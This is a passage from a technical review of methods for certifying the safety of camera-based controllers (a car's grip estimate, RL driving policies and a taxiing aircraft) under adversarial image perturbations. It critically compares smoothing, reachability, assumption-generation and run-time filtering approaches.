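The controller needs the cornering stiffness C, the sideways force a tyre produces for each radian of slip. Yang and colleagues use the classifier's label to select a range for C: 20,000–40,000 newtons per radian for snow, 40,000–60,000 for heavy rain, 60,000–80,000 for light rain and 80,000–120,000 for sunshine.

In the second version of the method, the network predicts C directly and the smoothed prediction is the median over the noisy copies. Chiang and colleagues showed that under any perturbation of up to ε in the 2-norm, this median stays between the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) percentiles of the original predictions. These are the 31st and 69th percentiles when ε = σ/2, and the 16th and 84th when ε = σ.

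The interval must also allow for the clean error. Yang and colleagues assume that the median on the unaltered image is within β of the true stiffness, and they extend the interval to reach at least β on either side of the median. They then find it surprising that the interval contains the true stiffness for every ε, however large. The explanation is that they compute it from the unaltered image, where the median plus or minus β already contains the true value. A car under attack has only the altered image y′. Writing h_p(y′) for the p-th percentile of the noisy predictions on that image, a usable interval is

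[h_p(y′) − β, h_q(y′) + β], with p = Φ(−ε/σ) and q = Φ(ε/σ).

As with the distance estimates, this adds the clean error to a perturbation bound, and it holds only for attacks no larger than the ε chosen in advance.

### What the controller does with the range

The controller steers the car along the centre of its lane. Its state s consists of the car's sideways error, its heading error and the rates at which the two change. The equations of motion are linear, with coefficients that depend on the speed V and the stiffness C. Yang and colleagues use 𝓛₁ adaptive control, which splits the steering command in two:

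steering = −k_m s + π_ad.

The first part of the controller stabilises the car for a nominal stiffness taken from the range. The second part predicts how the car would move with that stiffness and compares the prediction with the actual motion. It uses the difference to estimate the effect of the wrong stiffness and steers to counteract that effect, using a filter to remove rapid changes from the correction.

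The range also determines the speed. The controller chooses the largest speed V for which a stability condition holds under all the uncertainty that the range implies. Certifying against stronger attacks widens the range, which makes this condition stricter and slows the car, in the extreme case to a stop.

### The end-to-end theorem

The theorem concludes that the attacked car's state always stays within some constant c₁ of its ideal course and its steering within some c₂ of the ideal steering. Its main assumptions are:

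- The range for the unaltered image contains the true stiffness.
- The perturbation is no larger than the certified radius.
- The range that the controller receives under attack contains the true stiffness and the nominal one.
- The linear model describes the car, and the controller reads the car's position and heading correctly.

For the classifier, Yang and colleagues derive the third assumption from the first two, but the derivation fails. Suppose it is raining heavily and an attack changes the label to "snow". The label is in the safe set, but the controller receives a stiffness range of 20,000–40,000 while the true stiffness is between 40,000 and 60,000. One repair is to give the controller every range for which the label would be safe. For "snow", these ranges run from 20,000 to 120,000, which would make the car very cautious. Another repair is to prove that a controller tuned for poor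 grip also works with good grip. That is plausible for the speed, but the steering also depends on C, and the paper contains no such proof.

The theorem's stability guarantee also does not ensure that the car stays in its lane. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. If c₁ allowed a sideways error of one metre, the car could leave its lane even though the theorem held. A safety proof requires a value for c₁, and the theorem shows only that one exists.

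### The driving experiments

Yang and colleagues tested the method on three sets of images. Carla has 12,000 images from a driving simulator and RobotCar has 6,000 real images, each covering three kinds of weather. RTK has 1,200 real images of asphalt, cobblestone and sand. The baseline was the same system without smoothing. An attack called projected gradient descent searched for perturbations that raised the predicted stiffness and so made the car drive too fast. The table gives the resulting instability score, where 0 means stable. For the smoothed classifier, it shows the best of three noise levels.

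| Images | Classifier | Smoothed classifier | Direct prediction of C | Smoothed prediction of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 200.0 | 6.36 | 200.0 | 0.0 |
| RTK | 37.5 | 18.99 | 200.0 | 0.0 |
| RobotCar | 61.5 | 6.82 | 200.0 | 0.0 |

Smoothing helped in every case, but these results were measured under one attack, not certified. The certified radii ranged from about 0.6 at the lowest noise level to about 2 at the highest. The paper gives the size of the attack as 255 without naming a scale. If 255 is on the same scale as the certificates, the attack is over a hundred times the largest radius. If it refers to pixel values from 0 to 255, it corresponds to a radius of 1, which some of the certificates would cover. Either way, the smoothed classifier's remaining instability shows that the theorem did not apply to all the attacked images.

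The radii are small. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.6 lets an attacker change every value by only 0.4/255. The attacker could instead concentrate the whole change on a few pixels, which the ∞-norm bounds used earlier would exclude.

Predicting C directly gave perfect stability but a lower speed, about 16 to 17 in the paper's units against 28 to 29 for the classifier. The speed was this low even without smoothing or an attack. Attacks meant to slow the car had little effect. In the results table, the speed on Carla fell from 29.42 to 27.36 without smoothing and stayed at 29.41 with smoothing, although the paper's text describes a fall from about 28 to 13.

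None of the image sets included grip measurements. Yang and colleagues treated the midpoint of each label's range as the true stiffness, so the experiments cannot establish the β that the theorem requires. The images were also fixed in advance, so the car's speed and steering did not affect what the camera recorded next.

### TASC: following the attack step by step

*Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2024; first released in December 2022) certifies a loop in which each action affects the next image. The controller is trained by reinforcement learning, which means it learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) had already certified such controllers by showing that an attack leaves the chosen action unchanged and by giving a lower bound on the total reward.

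Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik object that reward mixes safety with efficiency. Suppose a car earns one point per metre and loses 100 points in a crash. A run of 500 metres that ends in a crash earns 400 points, while a safe run of 300 metres earns 300. A certificate that the reward is at least 350 would not rule out a crash. Safety is a condition on the car's true state, for which an image is only indirect evidence.

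Their model is a deterministic, partially observable Markov decision process. "Partially observable" means that the controller receives an observation y and not the state s. "Deterministic" means that the state and the action fix the next state exactly:

sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, aₜ), yₜ = O(sₜ).

The adversary may replace every yₜ with a different observation within ε of it. The controller should maximize reward without ever entering an unsafe state.

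During training, a simulator can supply the true state, which the controller will lack on the road. Partially supervised reinforcement learning uses it to train the network to predict the state from the image, and the controller acts on the prediction. Designers can therefore measure the prediction error separately from the quality of the driving. Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik combined this method with two forms of adversarial training, which exposes the network to attacks while it learns. They report better certified safety with high reward and accurate state predictions. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later replaced individual attacks in training with the whole set of permitted perturbations, to make the controllers easier to verify.

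The certifier, TASC, searches a tree of possible futures:

1. It begins at a known state and takes the observation that belongs to it.
2. It determines which actions some permitted perturbation might cause.
3. It computes the next state for each of these actions and checks whether that state is safe.
4. It repeats the process from each new state until it reaches the chosen number of steps, K.

The method is sound, so if the search finds no unsafe state, no adversary who stays within ε at every step can cause a violation within K steps. TASC accepts a change of action if both actions lead to safe states, which avoids the excessive strictness that Yang and colleagues criticise. It also needs no separate bound on the clean error, because it follows what the network does on each observation. However, it needs the exact function O, which nobody has for a real camera.

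Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik ran the certification for 5, 10 and 15 steps. Fifteen steps cover 1.5 seconds of driving if each step lasts a tenth of a second. With three possible actions at every state, the tree has 243 paths after five steps and more than 14 million after fifteen. It has far fewer if perturbations can seldom change the action. For example, with two possible actions at every third step and one at the others, there are 32 paths after fifteen steps. Training for robustness therefore makes certification faster and more likely to succeed.

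### How uncertainty grows over a trajectory

In TASC, uncertainty about the future takes the form of more and more branches. Methods that compute a reachable set instead keep a single set whose width can grow, sometimes for no physical reason. Suppose a car is x metres from the centre of its lane, and in every step the controller removes half of the offset it estimates. If the estimate is wrong by e, with |e| ≤ 0.2 metres, the new offset is

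x − 0.5(x + e) = 0.5x − 0.5e.

Each step halves the offset and adds at most 0.1 metres, so a car that starts in the centre stays within 0.2 metres of it. A verifier that bounds the offset and the correction separately, as interval arithmetic would, turns a bound of w on the offset into w + 0.5(w + 0.2) = 1.5w + 0.1 at the next step. Its bound is 1.3 metres after five steps, 11 metres after ten and 87 metres after fifteen. TASC avoids this problem because every node of its tree is an exact state, but it cannot start from a range of positions unless someone divides the range into separate states.

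The growth can also reflect real drift. If an attack can push a car 0.1 metres to the left in every step and the controller doesn't correct for it, the car with 0.85 metres to spare leaves its lane in the ninth step, even though a certificate that tolerates 0.1 metres per step would have passed every step. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) likewise note in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a controller that is robust at every step can still become unsafe as errors compound.

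The 2023 method has no such accumulation because each image yields a new range for the grip, regardless of earlier ranges. Its stability theorem also has no time limit. Both properties depend on the assumption that the car always knows its position and heading, the quantities in which error would build up. The theorem also considers only one range at a time. An attacker who changes the label from image to image, within the safe set, makes the controller switch between settings. Switching between controllers that are each stable can produce an unstable system, and the theorem does not rule this out. The run-time filter in *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) also starts afresh with every image, but its sets contain the vehicle's possible states.

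The certificates also differ in how they limit the attacker. TASC allows a perturbation of up to ε in every step. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025), which certifies expected reward, limits the total over the run by requiring √(Σₜ ‖yₜ′ − yₜ‖₂²) ≤ τ. An attack of equal size in all T steps can then use only τ/√T in each. That is about τ/4 for 15 steps, but about τ/190 for an hour of driving at ten images a second. A total budget suits an attacker with a few brief opportunities, but a certificate based on it gives little assurance against one who controls the camera feed throughout.

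### What later work changed

Later work has extended parts of both methods. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) trains controllers that a verifier can prove safe for K steps. Training starts with one step and gradually lengthens the horizon, using a memory of states that came close to danger to keep the earlier steps safe. If no single controller can be verified for all starting states, the method trains several and chooses among them based on the starting state. On driving and drone tasks, the verified horizons were up to ten times as long as those of earlier methods. However, these controllers observe the true state, and a known neural network describes the dynamics, so the result does not cover attacks on a camera.

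In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) also give the controller a set of possibilities, as Yang and colleagues did. They infer which states could have produced a network's output, and a cruise control acts on the riskiest one. This kept the car safe in 33 of 45 simulated scenarios that had ended in a violation without it, and increased completion time by 2.8% on average. The perception errors came from conditions such as rain and fog, not from a bounded adversary, and the sets came from data, so the method does not prove safety under attack.

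Smoothing is risky for some controllers. If a drone can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, the average of the two actions may steer it into the obstacle. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) avoids this by smoothing each group of similar actions separately, though its guarantee covers the controller's output at each time step, not the resulting flight.

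Reward also remains a common target for certification. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) bounds the expected utility of the total reward. This utility can give bad outcomes more weight, but the bound does not rule out an unsafe state. Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for proofs over many steps, so it is hard to tell how much further the newer methods reach than TASC.

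TASC takes the function from states to images as given, but other research studies that function directly. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) constructs a mapping from states to images that a verifier can bound, and uses it to compute reachable sets for image-based controllers. It models the uncertainty as geometric changes to the image, because bounding each pixel separately misses the structure of many real effects.

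## A taxiing aircraft steered by camera: verifying the whole loop before deployment

TASC requires the exact function from states to images, which isn't available for any real camera. Researchers have tried several substitutes for this function on one simple task, keeping a taxiing aircraft on the runway.

### The runway task

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, simulate a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan that taxis at 5 m/s with a camera on its right wing. Two numbers describe the aircraft's state: its sideways distance p from the centreline, in metres, and its heading error θ, the angle between its nose and the runway. Software crops each image and shrinks it to 8 × 16 grey pixels, from which a network estimates p̂ and θ̂. The controller then sets the steering angle, in degrees, to

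φ = −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂,

and the aircraft moves according to

p ← p + vΔt sin θ, θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ,

where v is the speed and L = 5 metres is the distance between the front and back wheels. The runway ends 10 metres to either side of the centreline.

Under the control law, if the network always overestimates p by e metres and θ by h degrees, the aircraft settles parallel to the runway at p = −(e + 0.59h), where the steering angle is zero. A constant heading error of 10 degrees therefore shifts it by 5.9 metres, and one of 17 degrees takes it off the runway. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer had already found sequences of pixel noise that made a network steer the aircraft off the runway.

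### Which images belong to which position

To compute a reachable set, a verifier needs a description of the images the camera might produce at each position and heading. It cannot allow every possible image. Splitting the range of each of the 128 pixels in half would already give 2¹²⁸ combinations to check, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Almost none of them look like a runway, and the network's estimates for those that don't could be anything.

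The camera image depends on the aircraft's position and heading, but also on the light, skid marks and whether a dash of the centreline is in view. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), there are no established methods for mathematically describing the range of images a system might encounter in the real world.

### Replacing the camera with an image generator

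Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. A generator produces images, and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator G takes as inputs the aircraft's state s and two latent variables z, which account for differences between images taken in the same state. The training data were 10,000 simulator images from a 200-metre stretch of runway, with positions up to 11 metres from the centreline and headings up to 30 degrees off. To suit existing verification tools, they then trained a smaller ReLU network, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, to imitate the generator.

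Feeding the generator's output into the perception network κ gives a single network, κ(G(s, z)), with four inputs instead of 128. The verification has four steps:

1. Divide the states into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, compute the smallest and largest steering angle that the controller could choose for any state in the cell and any latent variables between −0.8 and 0.8.
3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell that the aircraft could occupy next.
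4. Mark all cells that lie off the runway. Then mark every cell from which the aircraft might reach a marked one, and repeat until no new cells qualify.

An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell stays on the runway. The result for a marked cell is inconclusive, because the ranges in steps 2 and 3 may include moves that the aircraft would never make.

The analysis proved the aircraft safe from every position on the runway, provided that its heading error was reasonably small. The paper doesn't give the percentage of starting states that are safe. Some of the remaining starting states are unsafe even with perfect estimates. For example, if the aircraft starts 8 metres from the centreline, pointing 30 degrees outwards, and the controller updates the steering once a second, it drifts to about 10.1 metres before it turns back.

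A second analysis began with every position on the runway and heading errors of up to 10 degrees. After 16 seconds the reachable set had shrunk to a small region around the centreline, and it stayed there. This alone doesn't prove that the aircraft stays on the runway during those 16 seconds, since an aircraft that starts at the edge and points outwards leaves the runway at once.

The latent variables can take new values at every step, so the proof also covers runs in which the centreline dashes jump from one image to the next, which makes it stricter than necessary in this respect. But the generator learned from one stretch of runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. They also left out added noise, so the proof covers variation within the generator's images but not a perturbation ε added to them.

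### The gap between generated and real images

The guarantee holds for images that the generator can produce. To see how well these cover the simulator's images, Katz and colleagues searched for the generated image of the same state closest to each training image, using Euclidean distance, where changing one pixel from white to black counts as 1. For the generator used in the proof, the worst match was an image near the edge of the state space, where the runway's edge line was at a slightly wrong angle. Another small generator, trained directly against the discriminator, did much worse because it produced only images between two dashes and left out large parts of the centreline.

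In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) later compared the generator's output with images not used to train it and found a root-mean-square error of 0.0407 per pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is about 10/255, or five times the perturbation of 2/255 that the car-following study allowed its adversary. The generated images can therefore differ from the camera's by more than that adversary could change them.

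In principle, one could treat this gap like an attack. If every real image lies within r of some generated image of the same state, and an adversary can change it by at most ε in the same measure, then every attacked image lies within r + ε of a generated one. A proof for all perturbations of that size would therefore cover the real camera under attack. But nobody can prove that every real image lies within r of a generated one, because the distances are known only for the images that someone has compared. The perturbation would also bring back the 128 dimensions that the generator removed, so the verifier could no longer tighten its bounds by splitting a four-dimensional input space.

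### Deriving what perception must satisfy

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) avoid modelling images. They verify the controller and the aircraft's motion without the camera and network, and calculate an assumption A that describes which estimates would keep the aircraft safe. The proof then has to show both that the controller and aircraft are safe as long as the estimates satisfy A, and that the camera and network always produce such estimates.

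Their algorithm computes the weakest such assumption, which allows every sequence of estimates compatible with safety. It lets the estimates take any value, finds all the ways the aircraft could reach an unsafe state, and works backwards to the last estimate that could have prevented it. The assumption forbids exactly the estimates after which no later estimate can keep the aircraft safe.

The test case is TaxiNet, a system that guides an aircraft along a taxiway. Its network has 24 layers and is far larger than the one Katz and colleagues verified. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and 35 degrees of the correct heading. The coarsest model has three positions (left, centre or right), three headings (left, ahead or right) and three steering commands (left, straight or right).

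Suppose the aircraft is in the centre and points ahead, but the network reports that it is on the left. The controller steers right, and the aircraft ends up on the right, pointing right. Going straight would now take it off the taxiway, and another right turn would exceed the 35-degree limit, so the next estimate must make the controller steer left. Three of the nine possible estimates do so: "on the right, pointing right", "on the right, pointing ahead" and "in the centre, pointing right". Only the first is correct, but all three are safe, so the assumption tolerates the initial mistake and two possible mistakes in the next estimate.

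The computation scales well because it does not depend on the network's size. The coarsest model has 99 states, and its assumption has 7 states and takes 0.08 seconds to compute. The model with 101 position intervals and three heading intervals has 92,709 states. Its assumption has 301 states and takes 81.5 seconds to compute on a laptop.

The second part of the proof must show that A always holds for the camera and network. Păsăreanu and colleagues call a formal check infeasible, because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and its surroundings precisely. They suggest testing the network against requirements taken from the assumption, such as the three permitted estimates above. One could also prove, for a given test image, that no perturbation within ε leads to a forbidden estimate. This would cover adversarial perturbations, but only of the images tested.

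The alternative is to monitor the assumption while the aircraft is moving and abort if an estimate violates it. A monitor has no access to the true position, so Păsăreanu and colleagues computed a second assumption that refers only to the estimates. The estimates are enough because the model is deterministic and the starting position is known. They determine the commands, which in turn determine the aircraft's position. A real aircraft also responds to wind and a slippery surface, so its position would gradually drift from the calculated one. The guarantee would then require a model that allows for such disturbances, which would make the assumption stricter.

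Within the model, the monitor protects against any attack on the camera, however large the perturbation, as long as aborting is safe. But an attacker can force an abort at will, and ordinary errors cause aborts too. Păsăreanu and colleagues used the network's errors on 11,108 images to estimate the probability of such an abort. It approached 1 as the run grew longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

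### Light and dark: the scenario-based version

One can calculate how often errors would lead to an accident, rather than forbid errors altogether. Watson and colleagues do this for TaxiNet. They use a table of the probability of each estimate given each true state, measured on test images. Combining this table with the controller and the aircraft's motion gives a Markov chain, a model in which the current state determines the probabilities of the next.

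A single table can mislead if it combines test images from different conditions. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. When the aircraft was in the centre and pointing ahead, 499 estimates from dark images were correct and 621 placed it in the centre but turned to one side. Watson and colleagues therefore use a separate table for each condition. A scenario is 20 consecutive time steps under one condition, and scenarios can follow one another in any order.

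For each scenario, the method computes a matrix A and a vector b. Entry (s, s′) of A is the probability that an aircraft starting in state s ends in s′ without an accident, and entry s of b is the probability of an accident. Two scenarios in succession then have

A = A₁A₂, b = b₁ + A₁b₂.

The aircraft either has an accident in the first scenario or survives and starts the second from wherever it ended up. Computing the matrices for TaxiNet took 79.56 seconds, and combining them takes almost no time.

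The table below gives the highest accident probability over two scenarios. Each column requires a particular start with at least 90% probability, and the calculation assumes the worst case for the remaining 10%. The mixed row uses a single table for all images.

| Light | Centred and pointing ahead | Near the centre | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 | 0.099 | 0.215 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.371 | 0.452 |
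| Dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.570 | 0.455 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.613 |
| Mixed | 0.307 | 0.462 | 0.399 |

From a good start, the single table overstates the risk in bright light by a factor of ten and understates it in the dark by almost half. Watson and colleagues advise caution with the absolute values because the model divides the taxiway into only five strips and the heading into three ranges. For a simulated racing car with lidar, the same method gave an accident probability of up to 0.338 for four left turns in a row and 0.069 for four right turns, so the car's designers can see where to improve it.

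A further rule bounds the accident probability when the number of scenarios isn't known in advance. Suppose a condition on the starting state limits the accident probability to q in every scenario, and the condition holds again after each scenario that ends safely. The probability of an accident over k scenarios is then at most 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. Watson and colleagues proved this for bright light with q = 0.01, which gives at most 9.6% after ten scenarios. For any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, they needed q = 0.306, which gives a bound of 84% after five.

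None of these figures accounts for an adversary. The Markov chain draws a new error at each step, independently of earlier errors in the same state. If the network is wrong on 10% of images, the chain gives three errors in a row a probability of 0.1%. A shadow that stays in view could cause all three errors, so the true probability might be close to 10%. An attacker can choose the errors and their timing, and frequencies measured without an attack can't be used to predict how often that will happen.

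### Worst-case errors on the estimate

The Hamilton-Jacobi method of Lin and colleagues includes an adversary, who chooses the worst estimation error at every moment. In their taxiing study, they use Katz and colleagues' controller, with the angles in radians. It is simple enough that the worst error can be calculated exactly. The aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing along it, and must stay on the runway for 20 seconds.

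To limit the adversary, Lin and colleagues ran the perception network on simulated runway images and chose bounds on the errors in p̂ and θ̂ that contained a given share of the errors observed. The aircraft was provably safe with bounds that covered up to 99.68% of them. Each computation took at most two seconds on a graphics processor.

The limit is sharp, since the same controller was no longer safe at 99.7%. The method could show why controllers fail. If the controller reacts too strongly to the estimated position, an error in that estimate makes the aircraft overcorrect and run off the runway. If it reacts too strongly to the estimated heading, an error can make it steer as if the aircraft were parallel to the centreline while the aircraft drifts away. Lin and colleagues computed the safety margin for many pairs of gains and found controllers that stayed safe at 99.7%.

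Errors outside the bounds still matter because the proof does not apply to a run that contains one, although such an error need not cause an accident. If the aircraft used one image a second and each error had an independent 0.32% chance of falling outside the bounds, about 6% of 20-second runs would contain at least one such error.

For an attack on the camera, the bounds would have to cover both the clean error and δ, the effect of the perturbation. The study does not derive δ from ε. If it did, the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation could stay the same.

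The Hamilton-Jacobi method also gives less pessimistic results than computing reachable sets as boxes or similar shapes. On a simulated rover with a neural controller, the set of states that the established tool NNV flagged as possibly unsafe was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the Hamilton-Jacobi set, and the ratio grew with the length of the run. Random testing can instead underestimate the unsafe set. For another controller, 10,000 simulated runs from each grid state missed many unsafe starting states that the Hamilton-Jacobi method found. However, the method needs a grid over the whole state space. With 101 points in each dimension, a three-dimensional grid has about a million points and a six-dimensional grid would have about a trillion.

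### Drawing the image from scene geometry

Some scenes are simple enough to describe without a learned generator. Estornell and colleagues divide an image into objects, such as the two links of a jointed arm, and describe how each one moves, turns or changes size with the state. For a joint angle between 40 and 45 degrees, for example, the verifier computes lower and upper limits on the value of every pixel the link might cover. It then layers the objects on top of one another and bounds the pixels of the complete image. Finally, it uses the usual linear bounds to carry these limits through the controller and the equations of motion.

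These image bounds are sound as long as the description of the scene is correct. Estornell and colleagues tested the method on three standard control tasks: a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and a jointed arm. In each task, the reachable sets contained every sampled state and stayed useful for several steps, but they became looser over time. For the jointed arm, they were also looser with larger images.

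These images vary only because they cover a range of states. The paper does not include an adversary, though one could easily be added by lowering each pixel's lower limit by ε and raising its upper limit by ε before analysing the controller. A runway would be harder to describe than a pendulum, because rubber marks, shadows and changing light are not movable objects with known shapes.

### One image per state, or many

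In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) return to learned images but drop the latent variables. They argue that because these variables have no physical meaning, nobody knows how wide their ranges should be, and wide ranges add images that the camera would never produce. Their generator, a deterministic world model, produces one image for each state. They train it with extra weight on the pixels that influence the controller and a penalty for images that lead to a different action than the real image does. On four tasks, the verifier's bounds on the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN.

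"Action-guided" refers to how the method divides the starting states. A cell can remain undecided because it contains both safe and unsafe states, or because the bounds are too loose. In the second case, the method tries halving the cell along each dimension, simulates one run from the centre of each half, and keeps the cut for which the controller's actions differ most. With a pole balanced on a cart, 8.18% of the starting states remained undecided after 800 seconds, compared with 21.88% when the verifier halved every dimension.

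A single image per state removes the variation that made verification hard, but some of that variation is real. TaxiNet is much less accurate on dark images than on bright ones, and one image cannot represent both. Akinwande and colleagues therefore keep the latent variables and give them a physical meaning. Their stochastic world model takes the state, which determines the geometry of the image, and a few conditions such as lighting, which change its brightness and contrast. Each condition has a stated range, so the proof covers a definite set of conditions. On the runway images, a model of this kind had an error of 0.0320 per pixel, compared with 0.0407 for the earlier generator of about the same size.

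They ran the verification itself on a car that must brake for an obstacle, starting up to 60 metres away and at up to 30 m/s. The method first simulates runs from each cell and sets aside any cell from which a run fails. For the rest, it computes reachable sets forwards, splitting cells where necessary, then works backwards from the collision to find which states could lead to it. With a GAN as the camera, the method proved 6,536 cells safe, 3,774 of them in the backward step. An earlier method by Cai, Fan and Bak had proved 2,669 cells safe and left 38% undecided.

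Most of the failures in this test have little to do with perception. Full braking slows the car by 7.93 m/s², so at 30 m/s it needs 57 metres to stop. No controller could stop in time from 31.5% of the combinations of starting distance and speed. The simulations found failures in 34.6% of the cells, and a cell counts as failed even if only part of it is unsafe.

The GAN-based system, which has been fully decided, has less faithful images than the world model. On a similarity score where 1 means identical, the GAN reached 0.449 on new grey images and the world model 0.713. The world model scored 0.823 on colour images, but the verification with it is still incomplete and used a simpler perception network than the original benchmark. Ten GPU-hours were enough to prove 120 cells safe with the simpler network but only 10 with the original, although the original's distance estimates were more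 than twice as accurate.

The table compares these results. "Decided" means proved safe or shown to fail.

| Method | Verified task | Images | Added ε | Starting states | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | Taxiing | 8 × 16, grey | None | Safe region, no percentage | Not given |
| Lin and colleagues | Taxiing | Only through measured errors | Bounded error on the estimate, no pixel ε | One start, safe up to 99.68% coverage | Up to 2 seconds |
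| Estornell and colleagues | Three control tasks | Up to 100 × 100, colour | None | No percentage | 0.12 to 26.2 seconds to bound the images |
| Geng and colleagues | Pole on a cart | 96 × 96, grey | None | 91.8% decided | 800 seconds |
| Akinwande and colleagues, GAN | Braking | 32 × 32, grey | None | 65.4% safe, 34.6% failed | 1,043 GPU-hours |
| Akinwande and colleagues, world model | Braking | 32 × 32, colour | None | 46.8% safe, 35.0% failed | 550 GPU-hours |

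Extending the methods that use generated images to cover attacks would require verifying κ(G(s, z) + η) for every η with ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε. Varying the latent variables z is not enough, because they describe what the runway or road might look like, and an attacker can add a pattern that no weather or light would produce.

### Why nobody has bounded the clean error

The proof for the car with a camera-based distance estimate had one premise without a proof: that the network's error is small on every unaltered image. Write I(s) for the set of all images that the camera can record in state s. The premise then says

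for all s and all y in I(s): |κ(y) − s| ≤ e.

This would be an ordinary verification problem if I(s) had a formula. The tools described above can bound |κ(G(s, z)) − s| for all states and latent variables when a generator G replaces I(s). But I(s) itself depends on paint, rain, low sun, dirt on the lens and whatever else may be on the runway. A proof can start from a description of these conditions, but it can't establish that the description is complete. Tests can't guarantee a bound on the error either, because the next image may produce a larger error.

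For some cameras, a small bound would be false for any network. Suppose the aircraft can be in two positions, p₁ and p₂, that produce the same image y. The network gives one estimate for both, and by the triangle inequality

|κ(y) − p₁| + |κ(y) − p₂| ≥ |p₁ − p₂|.

If two positions produce the same image, the network gives the same estimate for both, so at least one estimate is wrong by at least half the distance between them. For example, if fog makes two positions 6 metres apart look identical, no training can bring the largest error below 3 metres. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε makes this worse, because the two images no longer have to be identical. If no pixel differs by more than 2ε, the attacker can change both images into the one halfway between them. Shrinking images to 8 × 16 pixels makes verification easier but removes details that could help distinguish such positions.

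Each method replaces the missing bound with an assumption. Katz et al. and Akinwande et al. assume that their generated images include the real ones, or come close enough, though Akinwande et al. state that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera. Geng et al. assume only that the real and generated images lead to the same action, which they measured on test images but did not prove. Estornell et al. assume that the scene consists of known objects that move in known ways.

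Lin and colleagues assume that future errors will stay within bounds measured on test images, while Watson and colleagues assume that errors will be as frequent as they were in the tests. Both assumptions can fail when conditions change, as they did for TaxiNet in the dark. Statistical methods can attach a confidence level to these measured bounds and frequencies, but only for images drawn from the same conditions as the test images.

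Păsăreanu and colleagues need no assumption about images if a monitor checks the estimates. They do rely on a known starting position, an accurate model of the aircraft's motion and a safe way to abort. A defence that analyses the actual image during taxiing can also bound the effect of an attack without a model of every possible image, but it still has to assume a limit on the estimation error when there is no attack.

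## The taxiing aircraft under attack: a safety filter that verifies the network at every step

A proof before deployment has to cover every image the camera might record, but a check made during taxiing only has to cover the latest one. GUARDIAN, a safety filter that Rober and colleagues presented in February 2026, runs a network verifier on the latest image in every control cycle. It uses the result to compute all the states the aircraft could be in, and it overrides the steering if the planned angle could be unsafe in any of them.

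### Which states fit the image

Suppose the camera would have recorded the image y, and the adversary replaces it with ỹ, changing no pixel value by more than ε. The filter receives only ỹ, but the true image y must lie in the box of images within ε of ỹ. A verifier can bound the network's output over this box with the linear bounds from the first section. This one local certificate is enough, so the filter doesn't need a global bound for all pairs of images or a model of what runways look like.

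Each control step has four parts:

1. The verifier computes the lowest and highest estimates that the network could give for any image in the box.
2. The filter extends this range by the clean error e at both ends. The result is a set of states, X̄, that contains the true one.
3. The filter takes the steering angle that the ordinary controller has planned and computes its worst outcome over all states in X̄ and all permitted disturbances.
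4. If the worst outcome is acceptable, the planned angle goes through unchanged. Otherwise the filter substitutes the angle with the best worst outcome.

Suppose the network places the aircraft 7 metres left of the centreline, and the verifier finds that its estimate could be anywhere from 6.2 to 8.1 metres for images within ε. If the clean error is at most 0.5 metres, the aircraft is between 5.7 and 8.6 metres from the centreline. (These figures are invented.)

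The bound e on the clean error is still an assumption. Rober and colleagues propose calibrating it after training, but calibration covers only sample images. If e is too small, X̄ may not contain the aircraft's true state.

### A game between steering and disturbance

In the third part of the control step, GUARDIAN scores each possible outcome with a Hamilton-Jacobi value function, which measures the smallest margin that the best possible steering can guarantee from now on. The distance to the runway's edge is not enough, because an aircraft can still be on the runway when it is too late to turn.

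Let c(x) be the present margin, which is 10 − |p| metres for an aircraft p metres from the centreline, and let f(x, u, d) be the next state after steering u and disturbance d. The computation starts at a final time T with V_T(x) = c(x) and works backwards:

Vₖ(x) = min( c(x), max_u min_d Vₖ₊₁(f(x, u, d)) ).

This describes a game in which the controller picks the steering that maximizes the value, and the disturbance responds by minimizing it. With enough steps, the values converge to a function V. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the safe region Ω*. From any state in Ω*, some sequence of steering commands keeps the aircraft on the runway whatever the disturbances do.

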